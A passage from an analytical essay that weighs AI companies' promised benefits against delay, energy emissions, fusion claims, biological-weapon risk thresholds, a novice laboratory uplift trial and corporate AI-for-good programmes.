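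Progress in narrow AI could change Bostrom's answer considerably. If people became confident that ordinary medicine or specialised AI would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for safer superintelligence would lead to about as many deaths as waiting nine and a half years does now (5 + 45 × 0.1). Bostrom thinks such progress is more likely if AGI is still decades away. He also finds that people who discount the future at 3% a year would wait only somewhat longer even if death rates fell sharply.

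A reader commenting on *The costs of caution*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks why companies that own AGI would care for the poor when many people already die of curable diseases. If that problem continues, a delay would lead to fewer deaths than any of these calculations suggest.

### Amodei's extra year or two

In September 2026 Amodei argued for a delay in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on AI companies to coordinate their pace and gain "an extra year or two". That month he also said that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

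A person can consistently think that cures are a good reason to build powerful AI and that safety is a good reason to build it a little later. But if they are right about the cures, a two-year delay could lead to up to 124 million deaths on the most optimistic assumptions in the table, so to favor the delay they must think it would make AI considerably safer. Supporting a delay is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's claim that any slowdown amounts to killing people.

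Amodei's call makes the science case more credible in one respect, because he was willing to accept a later date for the cures he promises. It also makes those cures a weaker argument against regulation. If a chief executive who forecasts the end of cancer can accept a two-year delay, a legislator who proposes the same delay is not obviously indifferent to people with cancer.

During such a delay, companies could still build narrow tools for medicine, which is close to what Hassabis said he would have preferred. But by the time he said this, Google DeepMind had broken up the AlphaFold team.

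## Can promised gains in fusion and climate justify AI's energy use?

The disasters that Bostrom weighs may never happen, but AI's electricity use is already rising fast. Company leaders defend it much as they defend the larger risks, by promising benefits that outweigh the harm. They say AI will help stop climate change, partly by making fusion power work. This promise is easier to check than the promise of cures, because the harm and the benefit can both be measured in tonnes of carbon dioxide.

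### What companies and their leaders promise

Eric Schmidt, who ran Google from 2001 to 2011, argued bluntly against limiting AI to meet climate goals at an AI summit around the start of October 2024, which Invezz's *Former Google CEO prioritises AI investments over climate goals* (2024) covered. When an interviewer asked whether the world could meet both AI's energy demands and its climate goals, Schmidt replied that it would miss the goals anyway "because we're not organized to do it", according to ITPro's *We're not going to hit the climate goals anyway*. He added, "I'd rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it".

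Hanna and Bender describe Schmidt's argument as a claim that AGI will solve climate change, but the press quoted him speaking only of AI. The difference matters because most of the AI that cuts emissions today is not general. In *Eric Schmidt's Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, Gary Marcus points out that Schmidt has a large financial stake in AI companies. That is a fair warning, but Schmidt's own explanation is a better reason to doubt his bet. If countries will miss their climate goals because they are badly organised, better solar panels will not help them much.

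Altman's promises, which include fixing the climate, are larger and vaguer, but we can estimate the emissions from the 10 gigawatts that he thought might let AI cure cancer. Running continuously, 10 gigawatts would use about 88 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year, or 18% of what all the world's data centres used in 2025. At the average emission rate for data centres' electricity, generating it would emit roughly 38 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, about 0.1% of the world total. Almost anyone would accept those emissions in exchange for a cure, but it is much less clear that using the electricity would lead to one.

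For several years, Google representatives said that AI could cut global greenhouse gas emissions by 5 to 10% by 2030, about as much as the European Union emits. *The AI Climate Hoax*, by the energy analyst Ketan Joshi (2026), traces the figure to a 2021 blog post by the consulting firm BCG, which had extrapolated from its experience with clients. Google still used the figure in April 2025, in policy proposals for the EU. *New report calls Big Tech's AI climate claims greenwashing*, from the news aggregator Particle News, reports that Google defended its methods as grounded in the best available science. Consultants' experience with clients may be a reasonable basis for a guess, but it can't support a forecast of global emissions.

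Google's Solar API uses computer vision to estimate how much solar power a roof could produce. The company's 2025 environmental report also credited this tool with helping partners avoid 6 million tonnes of emissions, about 6,000 times what running it emitted. Joshi found in the footnotes that this figure counted the savings from all the solar panels, including those people would have bought without the tool. The estimate is therefore far too high, but if only one installation in twenty happened because of the tool, it would still have saved about 300 times what it emitted.

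### How DeepMind's controller shaped a fusion plasma

Fusion is the most ambitious of the energy promises. It joins hydrogen atoms into heavier ones and releases energy, as in the Sun. On Earth, this can be done in a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped vessel in which magnets hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have broken up into charged particles. The plasma is unstable. If it touches the wall, it loses heat and may damage the vessel, so a control system has to adjust the magnets thousands of times a second.

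In 2022 DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne announced that a neural network had magnetically controlled plasma in a real machine, the Tokamak à Configuration Variable (TCV). *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes how it worked.

Engineers usually calculate in advance what current each magnetic coil needs, then design several separate controllers to correct the plasma's position, current and shape. They have to redo much of this work for each new plasma shape. Degrave and colleagues instead specified the result they wanted and used reinforcement learning to train a program to achieve it. The program tried actions, received a score based on how close the plasma was to its target shape, position and current, and gradually learned which actions scored well.

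Training took place in a simulation of TCV because experiments on the real machine are scarce. Google DeepMind's *Accelerating fusion science through learned plasma control* (2022) explains that TCV can hold a plasma for at most three seconds and then needs 15 minutes to cool down. The simulator needs many hours of computer time for each second of plasma, so the team ran 5,000 copies in parallel. Training usually took one to three days. The team varied the simulated plasma's pressure and electrical resistance from run to run, since nobody knows the exact values on a given day, and penalised the network for entering conditions that the simulator models badly.

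On the real tokamak, a conventional controller started each plasma and handed over to the network within about a tenth of a second. The network then read 34 wire loops and 38 probes that measure the magnetic field, along with the currents in the coils, ten thousand times a second. Each time, it had 50 microseconds to set the voltages of all 19 coils from these readings. Nobody adjusted the network between the simulation and the experiment.

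In the opening test, the network raised the plasma's current, stretched the plasma, moved it 10 centimetres and ended it safely. Its typical error in the plasma's outline was 0.75 centimetres, well within the 2 centimetres the team considered reasonable, in a vessel 1.5 metres high. Networks trained for other goals produced plasma shapes that physicists want to study, including one close to the one planned for ITER, the large international tokamak now under construction. Another network held two separate plasmas in the vessel at once for a fifth of a second, which nobody had done on TCV before.

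Degrave and colleagues' result is impressive, though mainly a gain in convenience. Georgescu (2022) noted in *Machine learning helps control tokamak plasmas*, published in *Nature Reviews Physics*, that conventional methods could also produce the advanced plasma shapes, but the new method is more straightforward. Degrave and colleagues think existing methods could probably have held the two plasmas too, with much more work.

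The experiment also suited AI for the same reasons protein folding did. The network had a clear score, and a simulator gave it unlimited practice in place of plentiful data. It was small, with 266,280 parameters, and ran on an ordinary processor in TCV's control system. It could only steer a plasma in one tokamak. It is therefore poor evidence for general AI, and it hardly needed the giant data centres that supporters now defend partly by citing fusion's promise.

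### How far this is from a power plant

TCV is a research tokamak and does not generate electricity. A power plant would need a plasma that gives off much more energy than the machine consumes, and would have to run for long periods while its walls withstand the heat. Good plasma control is necessary but far from sufficient. The simulator used to train the network did not model how heat moves outwards through the plasma, which strongly affects whether a tokamak can produce net energy.

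DeepMind has since worked on this gap. In 2024 it released TORAX, a free simulator that predicts how temperature, density and electric current change inside the plasma. On 16 October 2025, in *Bringing AI to the next generation of fusion energy*, Google DeepMind announced a partnership with Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), an American company building a tokamak called SPARC. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind partners with fusion startup* (2025), the deal formalized an existing four-year collaboration. CFS planned to use TORAX to find efficient ways of running SPARC before switching it on fully in late 2026 or early 2027. The partners will also test whether DeepMind's software can help operate the machine.

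Commercial Fusion's *DeepMind and CFS announce research partnership* notes that DeepMind is helping with modelling and operation, not changing SPARC's core design. Much of what SPARC needs to work has little to do with AI. In the same month, for example, CFS announced that independent reviewers had confirmed the test results for one of its main magnets. If SPARC produces net energy later this decade, as CFS plans, AI will deserve some of the credit, but it would be wrong to call SPARC an AI achievement.

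CFS hopes to follow SPARC with a 400-megawatt power plant in Virginia, which NEI Magazine reports should connect to the grid in the early 2030s. Running all year, it would generate about 3.5 TWh. About 270 such plants would be needed to supply the electricity that the world's data centres will probably use in 2030. Fusion may eventually supply a great deal of clean power, but it will not cut the emissions of the data centres that companies are building now.

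Some of those who promise fusion also have money in it. Alphabet has been an investor in CFS since 2021 and has agreed to buy 200 megawatts, half the Virginia plant's planned output. Altman has invested in Helion, another fusion company. These investments suggest they believe in fusion, but also give them a reason to promote it.

### How much electricity do data centres use?

The best figures on data centres' electricity use come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. Its 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, estimates that data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, 17% more than the year before. It forecasts roughly 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3% of the world's electricity. The IEA's 2025 report, *Energy demand from AI*, gave nearly the same forecast for 2030, 945 TWh, which is slightly more than Japan uses now.

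These totals include e-mail, video streaming and everything else that runs in a data centre. Joshi cites an IEA estimate, which the agency calls highly uncertain, that AI accounted for about 15% of the total in 2024. The agency attributes about half of the growth through 2030 to the kind of server that AI mostly uses. On those figures, AI would use about a third of data centres' electricity in 2030.

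AI is also becoming more efficient, with the IEA reporting that the energy needed for a given task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If people replaced every conventional web search with a simple AI text query, the queries would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres consume. However, video generation, step-by-step reasoning and agents can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request. The low energy use of text queries therefore does little to support the argument that scientific gains justify AI's energy use, because the general systems now producing scientific results are often agents, as in Anthropic's enzyme search.

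### Could AI save more emissions than it causes?

Generating electricity for data centres released about 180 million tonnes (Mt) of carbon dioxide a year, or 0.5% of the world's emissions from burning fuel, when the IEA published *AI and climate change* in 2025. The IEA expects this to rise to around 350 Mt by 2035. It could reach 500 Mt if AI spreads faster, according to an article by IEA analysts in RiEnergia.

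The IEA estimates that existing uses of AI could cut CO2 emissions by 1,400 Mt in 2035, which at face value is four times as much as all data centres emit. For instance, AI can spot methane leaks in satellite images so that oil and gas companies repair them sooner. It can also cut a lorry's fuel use by 5 to 10% through better routes and driving, and save around 10% of the energy a large building uses for heating and cooling. Joshi notes that employees of Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were among the report's reviewers, though that alone does not make the estimate wrong.

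The 1,400 Mt is what AI could save if businesses adopted these tools widely, and the IEA warns that there is "currently no momentum" to ensure that they will. Its survey of energy companies found that a lack of digital skills was the largest barrier. The table shows how the balance in 2035 depends on adoption:

| Share of the possible savings achieved | Emissions saved by AI | Net effect if data centres emit 350 Mt | Net effect if they emit 500 Mt |
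|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,400 Mt | 1,050 Mt saved | 900 Mt saved |
| Half | 700 Mt | 350 Mt saved | 200 Mt saved |
| A quarter | 350 Mt | None | 150 Mt added |
| A tenth | 140 Mt | 210 Mt added | 360 Mt added |

The table overstates AI's emissions because it attributes those of every data centre to AI. If AI causes only a third of them, as it might on the IEA's figures, businesses would need to achieve only about a tenth of the savings to offset AI's emissions. Defenders of AI can reasonably call this a modest requirement.

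But the table leaves out ways AI could raise emissions elsewhere. The IEA mentions that people might switch from trains and buses to self-driving cars. Joshi adds that oil and gas companies use AI to find and extract more fuel. AI may also speed up economic growth, which the IEA's 2026 update estimates would raise world energy demand by 1 to 4% in 2035. The update also estimates that well-documented AI tools could by then save about 3% of the energy the world's consumers use. These two effects might roughly cancel out, so it seems premature to claim a net saving with confidence.

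The savings are also small relative to total emissions. Even the full 1,400 Mt would be only about 5% of energy-related emissions, and Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025) quotes the IEA's conclusion that this is "far smaller than what is needed to address climate change". The RiEnergia article describes both the fear that AI will greatly accelerate climate change and the hope that AI alone will solve it as overstated.

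### Do the savings need general AI?

Nearly all the tools in the IEA's estimate are narrow. David Rolnick, a researcher who co-founded the non-profit Climate Change AI, has complained that companies blur the distinction between narrow and general tools. He wrote that the AI that helps the climate is generally very different from large language models, which use a lot of energy, and that "we can have the former without the latter".

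Joshi tested part of this argument by reviewing eight prominent documents that said AI would bring a net benefit to the climate. Four came from Microsoft or one of its executives, two were chapters of the IEA's 2025 report, one was Google's environmental report and one was an academic paper by the economist Nicholas Stern and colleagues. In September and October 2025 he found 154 separate claims in them that some use of AI would cut emissions, and recorded what kind of AI each claim concerned and the strongest evidence the document cited for it.

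| Result | Share of the 154 claims |
|---|---|
| Traditional AI, such as prediction or image recognition | 97% |
| Consumer generative AI, such as chatbots | 3% |
| Cited a published academic paper | 26% |
| Cited a company's website or report | 29% |
| Cited news media, institutions, campaign groups or unpublished papers | 8% |
| Cited no evidence | 36% |

Only four claims concerned consumer generative AI, all from a sustainability guide Microsoft published in 2023. One was that its Copilot tool helps programmers write code faster, which is not the same as cutting emissions. Joshi found no case in which a system such as ChatGPT had produced a substantial, verifiable reduction in emissions.

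Some of the evidence for narrow tools was also poor. The IEA cited an estimate that AI could prevent up to half of building material waste, which Joshi traced to the website of a company that sells construction cost estimates. Another IEA example, a 5% fuel saving by the cruise line Carnival, came from a maritime website with no named authors.

Joshi's review is good evidence of what kind of AI the industry was writing about, but much weaker evidence of how much carbon AI might save. It counts claims rather than tonnes of carbon, so a claim about one factory weighs as much as a claim about every power station. Joshi also did not examine the models behind the IEA's and Stern's totals. His conclusion that a net benefit is "utterly implausible" therefore goes beyond his evidence. Stand.earth, an environmental campaign group, goes further in its press release, *Report exposes Big Tech's AI climate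 hoax*, calling 74% of the claims unproven. Those claims did not cite a published paper, but a company may measure its fuel savings without publishing one. Joshi acknowledged when announcing the review that Stand.earth was one of the organisations that supported it.

Joshi's classification is also debatable in places. He counted a chatbot trained only on climate reports as traditional AI, though it uses much the same methods as ChatGPT. The documents he classified date from 2025 or earlier, before most of general models' scientific results.

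Joshi cites scenarios from the energy company Schneider Electric in which generative AI uses six to fourteen times as much electricity as traditional AI in 2030. For a rough estimate, suppose that AI causes a third of data centres' 350 Mt of emissions in 2035, or about 120 Mt, and that its emissions divide in the same proportions. Traditional AI would then emit about 8 to 17 Mt and generative AI more than 100 Mt. Nearly all the savings that the IEA counts would come from traditional AI, so a government could get them with a small fraction of AI's emissions.

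### The case for general AI's energy use

Defenders can reply that the IEA's estimate deliberately leaves out any breakthroughs that AI might bring. General AI might design a much better battery, or write thousands of narrow software tools that nobody has the skills to build today, which would remove the barrier that energy companies complain about most. If general AI emits about 100 Mt in 2035, it would need to cut the world's present emissions by only about 0.3% to offset that. A one-in-ten chance of a discovery that cut them by 3% would be enough on average, so Schmidt's bet is not absurd on these numbers.

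AI's energy use produces emissions now, but even a good invention takes years to find investors, factories and customers. Businesses have been slow to adopt the AI tools that already exist. *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*, an Eco-Business article on the IEA's 2026 findings, describes a widening gap between the growth of AI infrastructure and reform of the systems that support it. New inventions would face many of the same obstacles.

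General AI does not have to reduce emissions to justify its electricity use. People use electricity for films, air conditioning and aluminium without expecting them to reduce emissions, and they may value chatbots in the same way. Companies could say plainly that their products are worth the roughly 1% of world emissions that data centres may cause by 2030. They weaken this argument when they also claim emissions savings that come mostly from other kinds of AI.

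Bob Mumgaard, who runs CFS, makes a different defence. He told Axios that AI "can actually help the energy equation on the supply side too". Technology companies have money and need a steady supply of power, so they can buy from new kinds of power plant that other customers consider too expensive or too risky. The IEA finds some support for this. Since ChatGPT appeared, the share prices of some nuclear companies and energy start-ups have become more closely tied to AI. One data-centre operator recently signed a contract for a battery project four times the size of the previous largest. If such orders make batteries or reactors cheaper for everyone, the benefit could outlast the AI boom, even if AI makes no discoveries.

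But the same demand also helps gas. Shares in gas turbine makers have also followed AI, and their orders rose 70% in 2025. American developers who cannot get a grid connection quickly are planning gas generators on site, and the IEA thinks such generators may supply 15 to 27 gigawatts to data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. Joshi points out that American utilities now intend to keep some coal plants open longer, partly because of data centres. He also argues that data centres compete for batteries, turbines and finance that would otherwise help cut emissions from homes and transport.

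Energy policy and the companies' choices of what power to buy will largely determine which effect is larger. Alphabet's 200 megawatts from CFS will arrive in the early 2030s at the earliest. By then, gas plants that companies ordered in 2025 could have been running for several years, with decades of use left.

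## How do AI developers promise cures while warning of biological weapons?

The danger of biological weapons comes from the same ability that AI companies are promoting, whereas data centres' emissions are an unwanted side effect. To be useful to a vaccine researcher, an AI system has to be able to answer questions about dangerous viruses. Anthropic and OpenAI both publicly acknowledge this, sometimes promising cures and warning of weapons in the same announcement.

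### One premise behind both messages

The contrast between promise and warning is clearest in two essays by Amodei that use the same definition of powerful AI. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he called biology "probably the area where scientific progress has the greatest potential" to improve human life, a line McCarty quotes in *Levers for Biological Progress*. Fifteen months later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he asked what a national security adviser should fear if powerful AI, his "country of geniuses", really appeared. One of his answers was that if the geniuses simply followed instructions, terrorists could use some of them as mercenaries.

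Anthropic's announcements in May 2025 show the same pairing. It launched its *AI for Science program*, which focused on biology and gave researchers free use of its models. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) reports that on 22 May the company also announced tighter security around its new model, Claude Opus 4, partly to stop people using it to develop weapons.

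OpenAI put both messages into one post, *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (18 June 2025). It wrote that its models were already helping scientists identify the drugs most likely to succeed in human trials, and that they might soon help design better vaccines. It also announced new safeguards, which it told Axios would need "near perfection" (*OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, 2025). A month later it released ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, and treated it as its first system with "High" biological capability. OpenAI called this classification a precaution because it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

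In April 2026, OpenAI announced models for life scientists and said that 300 million people with rare diseases are waiting for better treatments, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). Later that year, OpenAI wrote in *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* that "the same capabilities" that help scientists develop therapies also matter for biological security.

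Both messages assume that AI will greatly increase what people can do in biology. If it doesn't, both the risks and the benefits will be smaller. AI could help beginners do what trained scientists already can, or help trained scientists do what nobody has done. Helping beginners is enough to make an attack with a known weapon more likely, but it would not cure Alzheimer's disease, because no expert knows how to do that.

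The harm could also come before the benefit, because a cure has to go through years of clinical trials and an attacker does not need a regulator's approval. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic says it must make sure that new risks "do not materialize ahead of their potential scientific benefits".

### How capability thresholds work

A capability threshold describes something dangerous that a model might help people do. The developer tests each new model against the threshold and adds safeguards if the model reaches it. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum from May 2025, explains that a company with such a policy commits to withholding a model it finds too risky until the safeguards are ready.

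Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. OpenAI's "High" level is close to CB-1. BABL AI's *OpenAI Unveils New Safeguards as AI Nears ‘High’ Capability Threshold in Biology* describes the "High" level as covering models that could help people with limited expertise create biological threats.

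A company can still sell a model that reaches the lower threshold. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how Anthropic responds by making dangerous uses harder and protecting the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, from theft. To make dangerous uses harder, Anthropic relies heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers and block the dangerous ones.

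Anthropic applied these protections to Claude Opus 4 because it was "unable to rule out" that the model had reached the threshold, according to a summary of the *System card*, the safety report published with the model. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said in a May 2025 press report preserved by Longterm Wiki that the model was better than earlier ones at advising novices on biological weapons.

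Sixteen months later, Anthropic (2026) still found it hard to be fully confident that any model had passed the CB-1 threshold. It treats Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as having reached CB-1 because the model is about as capable as earlier ones that it had "conservatively treated" in that way. In its 1 September system card for a similar model, Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic states more bluntly that the model "has CB-1 capabilities". Readers who see only that statement could easily mistake a precautionary classification for a measured result.

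Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 had not reached CB-2. Experts who tried to use it for the relevant kind of work found that it struggled to come up with new ideas. It sometimes misrepresented scientific papers because it relied on their abstracts, and made mistakes that users without expertise in the area did not notice.

Those weaknesses matter for medicine too, because finding an overlooked cause of Alzheimer's also takes new ideas, a careful reading of the literature and few unnoticed errors. Two months after Anthropic published this reassuring finding about weapons, Amodei told investors that the disease would be a relic within a decade. He was predicting what later models would do, so he did not contradict his own testers. But mentioning these weaknesses would have helped investors understand how much progress was still needed.

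The higher threshold, CB-2, has also changed. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a tracker of company policies, reports that the threshold used to focus on help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. By May 2026, a model met it only if it could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification.

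In June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the system card for its next two models, reported that one of them, Mythos 5, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" if it had no safeguards. Uplift is how much a system improves a person's ability to do something, compared with other available help. Anthropic still judged that the model fell short of the CB-2 threshold, though it called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". That judgment would have been harder to defend under the threshold's older wording. The newer wording may be a better test, but a company that writes the threshold, runs most of the tests and decides the result has a lot of discretion.

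Outsiders can check only part of a developer's risk assessment. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examined the public evidence and highlighted how much Anthropic's conclusion depends on tests that people have to run. These tests are slow to repeat and rely on the judgment of whichever experts take part.

### Does AI help beginners in a laboratory?

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best public evidence on how AI affects beginners' laboratory work. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions in a Massachusetts laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers.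 The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

The participants had five tasks, which together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus. The main measure was whether they completed the three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI managed it, and five without. Almost everyone had expected something different, including the researchers and the experts and experienced forecasters they had surveyed:

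| Completed all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Average forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The trial had only nine successes, and Hong and colleagues calculate that they would have had just a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success. They therefore combined the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. This analysis suggests that if seven in 100 novices completed the core tasks with the internet, about nine would with AI, with a plausible range of about five to sixteen.

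Smaller signs also point to a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

The AI group did worse than the models' scores on biology exams might suggest, partly because the models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and materials. Beginners usually could not spot these errors, though an experienced biologist might have. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos make it easier to learn what healthy cells look like. Over the eight weeks, the AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the people without it became more convinced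 that it would have helped.

The trial was easier than making a biological weapon in some ways, since participants had a fully equipped laboratory and never had to combine the tasks, but harder in others, since they could not study at home or ask anyone for advice. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case. The models tested are also now more than a year old. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board but no authority over its design.

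Developers' own tests are usually shorter and involve no laboratory work. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator: Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers in July 2025 and listed a trial with human participants only for Anthropic. This is a little unfair to OpenAI, which published a study of written answers in 2024, though with an older model. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while the other also had Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

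In Anthropic's test of planning, people who used Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those who did not. Hong and colleagues estimate an improvement of about 1.4 times for a typical laboratory task. Some of the gap between these estimates may be due to chance, because Anthropic's groups were very small. But a chatbot can also improve a plan more easily than it can teach someone to keep cells alive, so companies that test only plans will probably overestimate what novices can do.

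Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. The strongest current warnings, which concern well-resourced groups, therefore rest mainly on tests by the same companies that issue the warnings.

### What the safeguards cost biologists

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked the model from answering almost all questions about biology. A classifier sent them to a weaker Claude model, even when a user wanted help understanding a blood test. In early July, the company launched Claude Science, a platform that connects an AI agent to more than 60 scientific tools and databases (HLTH, 2026). Biologists could use other Claude models, but not Fable 5, the best one available to the public.

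On 7 August Anthropic announced that a retrained classifier had cut these diversions by about 85% in its tests. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* called the change "a rewrite, not a removal". Fable 5 still passes questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules to a weaker model. In the same announcement, Anthropic calls biology and medicine AI's "greatest opportunity" to do good but admits that the model "isn't yet usable" for professional biology research and drug development.

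A more precise filter would not remove the problem, because some good research looks dangerous. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the germ they want to protect people against. The developers of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, started from parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Someone with bad intentions can also describe a dangerous project as vaccine or drug research.

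Nobody has measured how much research the filters have slowed. A biologist whose question triggers the classifier still gets an answer from another model, so the loss is the difference between the two models, which may be small for routine work. Anthropic says the alternative was to delay Fable 5 for everyone by weeks or months. If the danger is as serious as the company believes, releasing the model with filters seems reasonable.

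Because of the filters, biologists generally get the least access to the models that are best at biology. Opus 5.5 has the same broad restrictions as Fable 5, while the weaker Sonnet 5.5 has narrower ones. Anthropic is responding by vetting people. According to *Expanding support for scientists*, it is working with the US government on a programme that gives life scientists access to its strongest models, and the first participants had enrolled by August. It also runs a Life Sciences Verification Program with looser filters for professionals. Well-known institutions will probably find it easiest to prove who they are, so small start-ups and laboratories in poorer countries may wait longest.

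### Specialised biology models

Narrow biology models are mostly not subject to this kind of control, and academic developers usually let anyone download them. In December 2025 the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design, which David Baker directs, released RFdiffusion3, a protein design model that does work that used to take several separate tools. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes this as part of a steady improvement in such models. Some developers take precautions at an earlier stage, as the Arc Institute in California did when it left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of the training data for its genome model, Evo 2.

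One reason to treat these models more lightly is that a protein design program does not give beginners step-by-step guidance, and its output is of little use to someone who cannot run a laboratory. It is more likely to help experts do something new, which is the concern behind CB-2 when the work is on weapons, but also what most people want from AI in medicine.

However, the distinction is weakening because general models can now run specialised ones. NTI notes that AI coding agents have made computational biology easier to enter, and Claude Science connects a general agent to tools for genomics and structural biology. A narrow model that was safe partly because few people could use it may become less safe once a chatbot can operate it for them. This is a problem for anyone who wants to restrict only general AI and keep the benefits of tools like AlphaFold.

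Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences, a safeguard that applies whichever AI model a customer uses. NTI reported in May 2026 that US legislators from both parties had introduced the first serious bill to require such screening. It would put little burden on biologists placing ordinary orders, and it does not depend on AI companies' assessments of their own products.

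### Do the companies mean both messages?

The simplest explanation is that the companies' leaders believe both messages. In July 2023, more than a year before he published his essay on cures, Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee that AI might help many more people carry out biological attacks within two or three years. Anthropic's filters are better evidence than his speeches, because they drive away customers in the field the company most wants to serve. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought the January essay was worth reading more for its remedies than for its warnings, which also suggests that it does more than raise alarm. But even if the leaders believe both messages, that does not show that a company is right to build the technology, because they still have to weigh the cures against the risks.

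Sceptics see these warnings, like those about jobs and AGI, as advertising. Quartz wrote that Amodei delivered his January warning "from a podium built out of venture capital". Hong and colleagues' results give the sceptics some support. In the summer of 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI were announcing new safeguards, beginners who used the companies' models did no better on the main test than beginners who did not.

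Advertising does not fully explain why developers warn about their models. A company that only wanted to look powerful would be unlikely to publish that its best model struggles to come up with new ideas. Reaching the CB-2 threshold would also presumably require costlier safeguards, so a company that wants to sell its model widely has a financial incentive to find that the model falls just short. Outsiders therefore have reason to worry that a chief executive's essay exaggerates the danger and that a system card understates it.

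The warnings can also become an argument for trusting a few companies, whether or not anyone intends that. If a model is too useful to give up and too dangerous for everyone to have, somebody must decide who gets it, and at present that is mostly the company selling it. In *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, OpenAI offers to pay for "trusted developers" to use its life sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, for work such as detecting outbreaks early. The projects sound worthwhile, but OpenAI chooses the developers, which makes it responsible for judging which biologists the public can rely on.

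Defenders can reply that some control is better than none, and that nobody can vet the users of a model that anyone can download. That is a good argument for restricting access, but someone other than the company selling the model could decide who gets it. The US government already decides which laboratories may hold the most dangerous germs and toxins. If it similarly licensed access to the strongest biology models, companies could keep warning about the danger without also choosing who may use the models.

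## Are companies' AI-for-good programmes a form of reputation management?

OpenAI's offer to pay for biologists to use its models is one of many gifts that AI companies make to science and charity. A company's motives affect whether such gifts are a good reason to trust it with AGI. If it gives mainly to improve its reputation, its gifts are weak evidence of how it will behave when the public can't see what it does.

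### The main programmes

Microsoft began AI for Earth in July 2017 with $2 million for the first year. According to *Microsoft investing $50 million in AI climate-change program* (2017), universities, companies and non-governmental organisations working on climate, water, farming and biodiversity got free use of Microsoft's cloud services and mapping tools. GeekWire reported that Microsoft raised the commitment to $50 million over five years that December, and that its president, Brad Smith, shared the news at a climate summit in Paris.

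Google launched AI for Social Good on 29 October 2018. It brought together existing research projects and added a $25 million competition, the AI Impact Challenge. According to Google's own report, *Accelerating social good with artificial intelligence*, 20 organisations shared the money and got coaching, cloud credits and a place on a six-month training scheme.

Anthropic's AI for Science programme, which opened in May 2025, offers researchers up to $20,000 in credits for the company's models, to use over six months. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches "AI for Science" grant program* gives the figure as $20,000 a month, probably by mistake. It also reports that applicants must pass a biosecurity review and that Anthropic excludes people in several countries, including China and Russia.

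All of these are tiny compared with what OpenAI promised on 28 October 2025. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor (2025), announced that the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, would commit $25 billion to two causes, but he gave no timetable. The first is health and curing diseases, starting with open datasets and money for scientists. The second is "AI resilience", meaning technical work to reduce AI's risks.

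The OpenAI Foundation also runs a smaller People-First AI Fund. It gave $40.5 million to 208 American community groups in December 2025, with no restrictions on how they spent it. In its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, the Foundation promises another $50 million for 2026.

### How to tell charity from publicity

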